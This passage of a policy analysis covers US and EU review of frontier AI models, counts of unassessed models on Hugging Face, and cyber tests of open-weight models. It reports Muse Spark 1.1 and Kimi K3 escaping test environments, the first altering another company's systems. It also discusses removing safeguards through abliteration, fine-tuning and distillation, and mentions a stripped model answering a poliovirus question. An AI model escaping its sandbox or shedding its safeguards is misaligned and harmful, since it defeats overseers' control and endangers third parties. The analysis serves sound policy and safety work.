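The clause ruling out mandatory licensing limits only what "this section" of the order authorises. Another clause preserves federal departments' existing legal powers, including the power to control exports, which the government used ten days later.

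### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later the White House presented it to staff from selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and said it did not plan to publish the framework. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that "state-of-the-art" refers to performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. His sources expected the rules to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything.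 They also thought a company and the White House could disagree about whether a model was state of the art.

During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

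The framework leaves out open models altogether, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios adds that, by its explicit terms, the framework can't be read as restricting open models after their release. Ramkumar describes the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. But his account of the covered group includes only closed American models, so Chinese developers apparently don't have to submit their models either.

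This exemption is hard to apply before release, when every model is closed in the sense that only its developer has the weights. Officials would have to go by the developer's plans. Press accounts don't explain how officials would treat a company that sells access to a model first and publishes the weights six months later, or one that promises to publish them and then changes its mind.

Officials presented the exemption as provisional. On 4 August they told industry representatives that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had done so, but because the framework was unpublished, they could have changed the rule without most developers finding out.

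### Why critics call it licensing

Officially, a company can release its model without the review. Critics argue that companies don't really have this choice, because the government has other ways to punish a developer that refuses.

The export directive of 12 June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made the threat credible. Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to supply a controlled item to the people the rule covers. The directive required a licence to supply foreign nationals, and this kept Fable 5 off the market for everyone for nearly three weeks.

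Other companies seem to have taken note. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while officials completed the framework. Industry executives told him that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised a safety concern. For this reason, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the framework was a "de facto licensing regime" and likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

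The comparison with licensing is fair regarding the pressure on companies, but this arrangement gives them less than a real licence would. A licensing law normally sets out what an applicant must show, and one who meets the conditions can expect approval. Nothing in the accounts of the framework suggests that a company gets approval at the end of the 30 days, or any protection from a later export directive.

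The same pressure would have much less effect on a developer that has already published its weights.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Before the executive order, the government got access to unreleased models mainly through agreements between individual companies and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new agreements let government staff assess models for national security risks before release, including in classified settings (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

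CAISI's agreements cover a company only if it and the government both choose to sign. CAISI doesn't have to offer an agreement to every company that wants one, and a company can decline to have its model tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the test methods or results.

Arrangements like these also depend on politics. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report that the US administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI their new models before release, and had dropped the request by 11 October. If the report is right, one government's request put another government's testing programme at risk.

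### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House's later statement lists under its parent company, SpaceX. The whole document is 308 words long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

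- **Technical controls** during training and deployment track whether models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor** independently assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** reads both sets of audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

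The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work before they have minimum standards to check against.

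Like Illinois's audit, the Accord's doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Illinois can fine a company that ignores its duties, but the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, described it as "no substitute for hard law" in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

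Unlike the August framework, the Accord applies to companies rather than types of model. Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so at least some open models now come from a developer that has promised to hire a safety auditor. But the Accord doesn't cover the firms that host or modify those models, so its controls apply only to the developer's own services.

The next table shows how unevenly the federal programmes overlap. The framework column relies on press accounts, since there is no official list.

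| Company | Named in a CAISI agreement by May 2026 | August framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes | Likely to be covered | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | May not be covered | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Unclear | Not signed |
| Meta | No | May not be covered; open models exempt | Signed |
| Nvidia | No | Open models exempt | Signed |
| Reflection AI (American open-weight start-up) | No | Open models exempt | Not signed |
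| Moonshot AI (Chinese open-weight developer) | No | Open models exempt | Not signed |

The three companies in the first row are in every programme, and the two specialists in open-weight models at the bottom are in none.

The position could change in 2027. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from 4 October to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory incident reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he speaks of requiring "frontier labs and other participants" to address harms, a phrase that might cover companies outside the Accord. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would give oversight to civilian officials instead of the national security agencies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports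 that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, was still rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the models. Exempt providers based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. The Act's copyright and training-data duties still apply.

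This makes sense because anyone can inspect a published model and learn some of what the documentation would have told them. They can't learn much about the training data from the weights, so those duties remain.

A model with downloadable weights qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its provider also publishes information about its architecture and how to use it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is too restrictive if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences include that permission requirement, so the Llama models don't qualify even though millions of people have downloaded them.

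A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or requires people to buy a service or hand over personal data to get access. It can sell extras and keep the exemption if people can use the model fully without them.

No model with systemic risk qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, however permissive its licence. Openness makes a model easier to study but no less capable of helping with a cyberattack. According to the Act's preamble, early notice of such models is also important because safety measures may be harder to put in place after an open release.

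The two exemptions treat the same model very differently. If the foreign laboratory in the earlier table published its 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model under the MIT licence, the EU would still require it to assess and reduce severe risks, while the American framework would exclude the model because it is open. A university that published a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Apache licence would avoid some documentation in the EU, but it would not have been asked for a safety assessment even if the model were closed.

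### Should open models be exempt from review?

The August framework assumes that a developer can keep a model in a secure environment, give it to chosen partners first and change it if something goes wrong later. Supporters of the American exemption argue that an open-weight developer loses these options on the day of release, and that a good test result may mean little if the people who download the model can remove its safeguards within minutes.

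They also argue that restrictions would harm competition. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, campaigned in 2026 to promote the value of open models after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among the hosts of an open model pushes the price of using it towards the cost of computing. Chinese models have become the default for many developers, so a review that slowed American releases could send more customers to models that nobody in Washington had reviewed.

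Dahlkamp and colleagues also mention that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones in August. Testing a weaker open model may seem a poor use of the government's time if a closed model with stronger cyber skills has already been reviewed. But this is an argument for a capability threshold, which the executive order already provides, and an open model below it wouldn't need an exemption. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicts that the distinction between open and closed models will become harder to defend as open models catch up.

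MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be "a terrible idea", but thinks the campaign went too far in winning them an exemption from risk review. He points out that a model can cause harm in ordinary use, without anyone tampering with it. In July 2026, Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, the model had reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the new version from the tests that the old one needed. He adds that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

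MacCarthy accepts that people can remove an open model's safeguards. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus, and it answered, though the anecdote doesn't establish whether the answer was correct. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness. Customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and a competitor can distil its abilities into a new model that has none. In his view, developers shouldn't leave out a safeguard just because someone may remove it.

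The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can screen the training data and cut off the customer, but nobody can stop the owner of a downloaded copy. MacCarthy's argument doesn't require the two cases to be equal, though. A test of cyber capability measures what a model can do, and the result matters more if anyone will be able to use that capability without safeguards. The testers would have to examine the model with its safeguards removed.

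The argument about control has a similar problem, because the review takes place before release, when an open-weight developer still has the only copy of the model and can decide not to publish it. The government can still intervene after a closed model is released, as the Fable 5 case showed, but an open-weight developer can't fix much after release, so the review is the government's only chance.

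The competition argument is stronger, and it should influence how officials design a review. Thirty days is a long time for a small company to keep a finished model off the market, and the security requirements could cost more than it can afford. A shorter test would reduce that burden and still give the government some information about the model. Even the Manhattan Institute, which strongly favours more American open-weight models, would require independent risk evaluations. It proposes protecting the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing such an evaluation.

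### The fear of "government-approved" models

Some exempt companies are unhappy with the exemption. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories worry that customers will turn to closed models that appear "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

A hospital or bank choosing between two models may well prefer the one that the NSA has examined, though there is no evidence yet that customers behave this way. The executive order also lets developers and the government pick trusted partners for early access, and it directs officials to help critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and community banks, get covered frontier models where appropriate. If only closed models can be covered, their developers could gain customers with the government's help, and an open-weight developer would have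 no way to compete for those customers.

Secrecy makes this worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September. They argued that keeping it private entrenches the largest laboratories, which have seen the rules, while smaller ones have to guess. Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on published test questions but gains no such advantage from knowing who is eligible.

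The simplest remedy would be to let open-weight developers volunteer for these programmes. This would address the complaint about unequal treatment but do little for safety, because a developer with a worrying model could still choose not to join.

### Does an exemption encourage developers to publish weights?

If open models are exempt from a burdensome review, a developer might publish its model's weights to avoid the review. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) used game theory to study when such rules change a developer's decision in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

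Their model has two players. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A "specialist" then decides how much to improve it for a particular use. The generalist receives a share of the revenue if the AI model is closed, or indirect benefits such as a better reputation if it is open, in which case users take over the cost of running it. A regulator sets an openness threshold, and a generalist below it pays a penalty. This penalty can represent the cost of complying with rules that exempt open models.

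The generalist meets the required level only if the penalty it avoids, *p*, is at least as large as what it gives up. With the terms slightly rearranged, the break-even point is:

*p* = *θ* × [(*δ* − *ε* − *c*) × *R* + *A*]

Here *θ* is the required level of openness and *R* is the revenue from the finished model. Three terms are fractions of *R*: *δ* is the generalist's share, *ε* is the indirect benefit of openness and *c* is the cost of running the model. *A* is the cost of documenting and releasing a fully open model, which Qiu and colleagues assume rises with the quality of the base model.

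Suppose a model earns $100 million in a year and the developer gets half. Openness is worth 15% of revenue to the developer, running costs are 1%, and the rule requires a level of 0.5. If *A* is also $100 million, the developer would open the model only to avoid a cost of at least $67 million. Three quarters of that comes from *A*, and $100 million is far too high a value of *A* for a company that simply uploads its weights. Without *A*, the break-even point falls to $17 million.

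A 30-day review would cost this developer much less. Even if it delayed sales by the full 30 days, the company would lose about a twelfth of its $50 million share, or roughly $4 million. It would do better to accept the review and keep the model closed.

The result changes for a company that benefits more from openness. A chip-maker, for example, might publish a model to sell more chips to the people who run it. If that benefit is worth 45% of revenue instead of 15%, the break-even point falls to $2 million, and avoiding a $4 million delay is enough to make the company publish. These numbers are invented to illustrate that an exemption mainly influences companies that were already close to publishing.

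Companies with the strongest models are usually not in that position. Qiu and colleagues find that developers tend to keep a model closed as its performance rises, because they can earn more by selling access. Their data on real releases fit this finding, with closed models several months ahead of open ones. The American exemption is therefore unlikely to persuade a leading laboratory to give away its best model. It could well influence a company slightly behind, whose model might still have serious cyber capabilities and would be released without a federal review. The threat of another export directive would also make staying closed less attractive, though nobody can estimate well by how much.

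The EU's exemption gives developers less reason to publish a model's weights. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a provider that publishes them avoids only some documentation and can't charge for the model. Above the threshold, a provider has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

Qiu and colleagues treat greater openness as generally beneficial and acknowledge that they leave safety risks out of their calculations. They also consider only one generalist at a time, although a real developer may publish weights mainly to take customers from a rival. Their model is therefore more useful for judging which companies an exemption might influence than for estimating how many dangerous models developers would release because of it.

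## How many models lie outside, and how to count them

Nearly all AI models fall outside the programmes described so far, but they account for a much smaller share of use, because a few large companies' closed models account for much of it. Any single figure for coverage therefore depends on how much weight each model gets.

### A formula for coverage

Coverage can be written as:

*C* = Σ(*w* × *a*) / Σ*w*

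Σ is the sum over every model in the population. For each model, *a* is 1 if the model has passed an assessment suited to it and 0 if it hasn't, and *w* is the model's weight.

The assessment has to suit the model, so testing an open-weight model only with its safeguards on wouldn't be enough. Being covered by a law wouldn't be enough either. California's law covers the open-weight start-up in the earlier table but doesn't require any testing, so the start-up's model could still score 0.

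The simplest weight is 1 for every model. This shows how many models nobody has assessed, but it treats a student's abandoned experiment like a model with millions of users. Weighting by use, such as the number of tokens each model processes, gives the chance that a typical request goes to an assured model. A third option is to weight by expected harm, the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity. This is closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

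In an invented example, there are 10,050 models. Five are closed models that have all passed a suitable assessment, and they account for 60% of use. Another 45 are open-weight families, each counted as one model, and they account for 30% of use. The other 10,000 are derived models, which account for 10% of use. Nobody has assessed the open-weight families or the derived models.

| Weight | Coverage now | Coverage after assuring the 45 families |
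|---|---|---|
| One per model | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Use | 60% | 90% |

Assuring the 45 families barely changes the first figure but raises the second figure most of the way to 100%. Both would reach 100% if each family's assessment also counted for every model derived from it, but whether an assessment still applies depends on what the modifier changed.

To measure coverage by expected harm, we have to assume how much harm each kind of model causes per unit of use. Suppose an open-weight family causes three times as much as a closed model, and a derived model ten times as much. The three groups have weights of 60 × 1, 30 × 3 and 10 × 10, or 250 in total, so coverage is 60 / 250 = 24%. The next table compares this with other assumptions.

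| Assumed harm per unit of use (closed : open-weight : derived) | Coverage now | Coverage after assuring the 45 families |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 82% | 95% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 : 3 : 10 | 24% | 60% |
| 1 : 3 : 50 | 9% | 23% |

The first row might be right if the closed models are much more capable and capability matters most. The last row might be right if a few people seek out derived models without safeguards to attack someone. Coverage of the same population is 82% or 9% depending on an assumption that nobody can check precisely. A harm-weighted figure is therefore of little use unless its author also publishes the assumption.

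Weighting by harm can also lower coverage when assessments succeed. Suppose that, in the 1 : 1 : 1 case, the assessments lead developers to fix faults, which halves the harm from the five closed models. Their weight falls from 60 to 30, and coverage drops from 60% to 43% even though everyone is safer. To avoid this, the weights should reflect the harm expected before any assessment.

### Models on Hugging Face

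The usual source for model counts is Hugging Face. It had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to a summary of the company's mid-year report in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A repository is a page of files, so a model that three people have compressed and uploaded again appears four times.

Most of these repositories get little use. According to the same summary, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who had access to Hugging Face's full download records, found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had reached 200 by August 2025. These figures conflict, because lifetime downloads can't fall, yet the summary's percentage implies that only about 426,000 models had reached 200 a year later. The two counts must have used different methods, or one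 contains an error. By either count, more than half of the models on the hub had fewer than 200 downloads. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 models, or 2.24%, were linked to any of the public applications hosted on the site.

Downloads are highly concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute 49.6% of downloads to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 during any of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes the same percentage to the top 200 models alone, which looks like a mistake.

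The most downloaded models are mostly not the ones that worry safety researchers. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A programme that aimed to cover as many downloads as possible would therefore start with search tools and leave the most capable open-weight models until last.

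Many downloads don't involve a person, because software often fetches a small model automatically whenever its developers run a test. Longpre and colleagues tried to remove this effect by counting one download per user per day, which gave 2.2 billion for the whole hub over five years. That is not much more than the raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in seven months.

A narrower population makes more sense for assurance. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open language models and excludes classifiers, image generators and sentence-comparison tools. By March 2026, people and software had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama for 476 million, together about 70% of the total. The report lists only 24 organisations as the models' developers.

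That is far more manageable than 2.96 million, but "Qwen" would need more than one assessment. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models, and testing the largest would reveal little about the smallest. Small models dominate this narrower population too, with those under 10 billion weights getting about three quarters of downloads.

### Derived models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 that came directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantised, which means their weights were stored less precisely so that the model would run on a smaller computer.

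Nobody knows exactly how many models on the hub are derived, because the trees rely on uploaders to name the parent model. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between a parent and its child. This suggests that there were at least a few hundred thousand derived models, though the number of links isn't an exact count because some merged models have several parents.

Counts for a single family vary with the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Its August report, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, together about 8% of the hub. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so a programme that assessed each one separately would have to complete about 200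 assessments a day to keep up with this family alone.

Many of these models are close copies. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen published only 54. Three of the largest groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received more than 22% of recent downloads in the data that Longpre and colleagues examined.

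An assessor would often struggle to find out what a derived model's maker had changed. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of all models had no model card. Derived models usually had one, but on average it was about half as long as the parent's. Around 30% of these cards contained wording showing that software had written them.

The derived models that matter most for safety are probably those whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that many "abliterated" models, altered to no longer refuse requests, are available on Hugging Face and similar sites, but it doesn't give a number. Any count based on names and tags would miss models whose uploaders don't advertise the change, as well as ordinary fine-tuned models that lost some of their safeguards by accident.

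### Share of use and revenue

Token counts show that someone used a model rather than only downloading it. The best public counts come from marketplaces and gateways, which pass developers' requests to many different models.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs one gateway. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Their share of spending was only 8.6% in July, and less than 4% in the months before. The figures count only four open-weight developers that serve their own models, so they leave out Qwen and probably understate the total.

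Vercel's data allow a rough real-world version of the coverage calculation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies in all the federal programmes, processed 53% of the gateway's tokens in July. If all their models had passed a suitable assessment, which is a generous assumption, these companies would bring coverage by use to 53%. Coverage looks much higher when measured by spending, since the four largest frontier developers received 89% of spending.

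Use also moves quickly to new models. In July, 81% of Vercel's tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. A programme that assessed every model on the gateway in January and then stopped would have covered at most 19% of its July tokens. Downloads appear to shift much more slowly, as no model from 2026 had reached the hub's top 25 by August.

The most quoted estimate of open models' share comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI. Its 2026 report found that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), Mozilla's technology chief reworded this as "about a third of the world's AI work".

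Mozilla used a survey of developers and data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Open-weight models processed nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025 (Business Standard 2026), but that data excludes use of the ChatGPT app and purchases made directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the marketplace as a measure because it has a limited range of models and customers and favours models that developers can't easily buy elsewhere.

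Other estimates of open models' share vary widely. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* estimates that open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Older research cited by Longpre and colleagues is similar, with closed models at 80% of use and 95% of revenue. In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, however, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of tokens among the models he could classify as open or closed.

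Revenue is a poor measure of how much a model is used. An open-weight model's developer earns nothing when a hospital runs the model on its own computers, and hosts sell access cheaply. On Vercel, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of the average price per token. Token counts are also biased, because one long automated task can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that in June about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production, although such models handled 29% of tokens.

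### The Chinese share

Chinese developers' share affects coverage because these companies are outside the American federal programmes, as the Moonshot example showed. CAISI can still test their models without their cooperation by downloading published weights, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

Published estimates of the share range from 17% to 73%. Besides the sources already mentioned, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used a public dashboard of Hugging Face downloads, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimated use of the marketplace.

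| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of recent models of all kinds | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on the hub | Year to February 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | Downloads of models up to a year old | 2025 | Over 45% |
| Sacra | OpenRouter tokens, open and closed models | June 2026 | Over 50% |
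| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand | OpenRouter tokens, leading open models only | January 2026 | 73% |

The gap between the first and third rows is surprising because the dashboard accompanies the paper by Longpre and colleagues. The two rows cover different periods, and the dashboard counts downloads less precisely. The gap probably also arises because the 17% figure credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. The largest uploader of recent models was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other people's work. If it compresses a Qwen model, downloads of that version don't count as Chinese.

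All the rows fit the claim that Chinese developers lead American ones in open-weight models, but the lead can be narrow. In the data behind the first row, the American share was 15.8%, and unaffiliated individuals had a larger share than either country. The Manhattan Institute puts the American share at 36.5% for the year in which Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41%. None of the rows shows that Chinese models handle most of the world's AI use, because they all leave out the closed companies' own apps and direct sales.

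### What the counts miss

When a bank downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees, Hugging Face records one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and many people in China use a different hub, ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but argue that the broad trends hold because the available measures of use mostly agree.

That may be true of which families are popular, but it doesn't help count models that never appear in public. A company or criminal group can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data and keep the result on its own servers. Large developers also use unreleased models internally, and none of the figures above include them. Outsiders can't count any of these models, so even a perfect survey of the hub would measure coverage only among published models.

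Offline use makes open-weight models look less important than they are, but marketplace data overstate their share because they leave out people who go directly to a closed service.

### "Millions of unassured models"

Nobody has assessed millions of the world's AI models for safety, though a reader might well take this to mean millions of capable chatbots. Hugging Face has 2.96 million repositories, and even several thousand thorough assessments would leave nearly all of them unassessed. But the total includes image classifiers, compressed copies and experiments that hardly anyone has downloaded. In July 2025, only a little over a tenth of the models on Hugging Face generated text.

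Assurance is less hopeless than the number of models makes it look. Krikorian cites the two million open models already on Hugging Face in arguing that no single kill switch exists, and he is right that nobody can recall them all. But a programme to assess new models before release could start with the two dozen organisations that make the leading ones.

The rarely used models on the hub also matter, because someone planning an attack needs only one copy of a suitable model. A derived model that gave real help with a weapon but had been downloaded only three times would add almost nothing to a figure weighted by use, and the 200-download minimum that Longpre and colleagues applied would exclude it from the population.

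## What tests of uncovered models have found

A model that no assurance programme covers adds to the risk only if it can help with something seriously harmful and its safeguards are weak enough for someone to get that help. Outside testers have examined capability and safeguards in a few open-weight models, mostly the strongest Chinese ones.

Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. With that revenue, Z.ai would count as a small developer under the American state laws even if one of its models passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Its open models are also exempt from the federal August framework.

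### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Testers often express the capability gap as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that does about as well on the same tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The table shows its results and CAISI's.

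| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
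| CAISI, all tests combined | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which test skills such as attacking websites and working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years' practice. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

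The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", is a chain of 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even when new. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found GLM-5.2 strongest on short, well-defined tasks.

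Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's internal tests, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The newer models are also cheaper to run than Opus. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

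UK AISI didn't tune its set-up to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated their ability. However, the simulated network has no defenders and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so the results may overstate how well the models would do against a defended network. When a model stalls partway through, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the security skills for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The tests covered only cyber skills, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the lag in biology.

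CAISI reached similar figures by a different route. It assumes that every model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. It reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time. The lag is the age of the closed model with the closest score.

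The gap can look much smaller or larger on a single test. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. The private result is probably the better guide, because developers can't train a model, even by accident, on questions they have never seen.

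UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar estimate, using outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's original R1 had solved 16.7%, so even the weaker open-weight developers in these tests had improved quickly within a year.

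### What a lag of a few months means

Officials who test only the leading closed models can still learn something about the open-weight models that follow. If the 2026 lag holds and a closed model first carries out a certain kind of attack in January, they can expect an open-weight model to do the same between May and August. Defenders can use those months to prepare, as Pilz, Heim and Brown describe.

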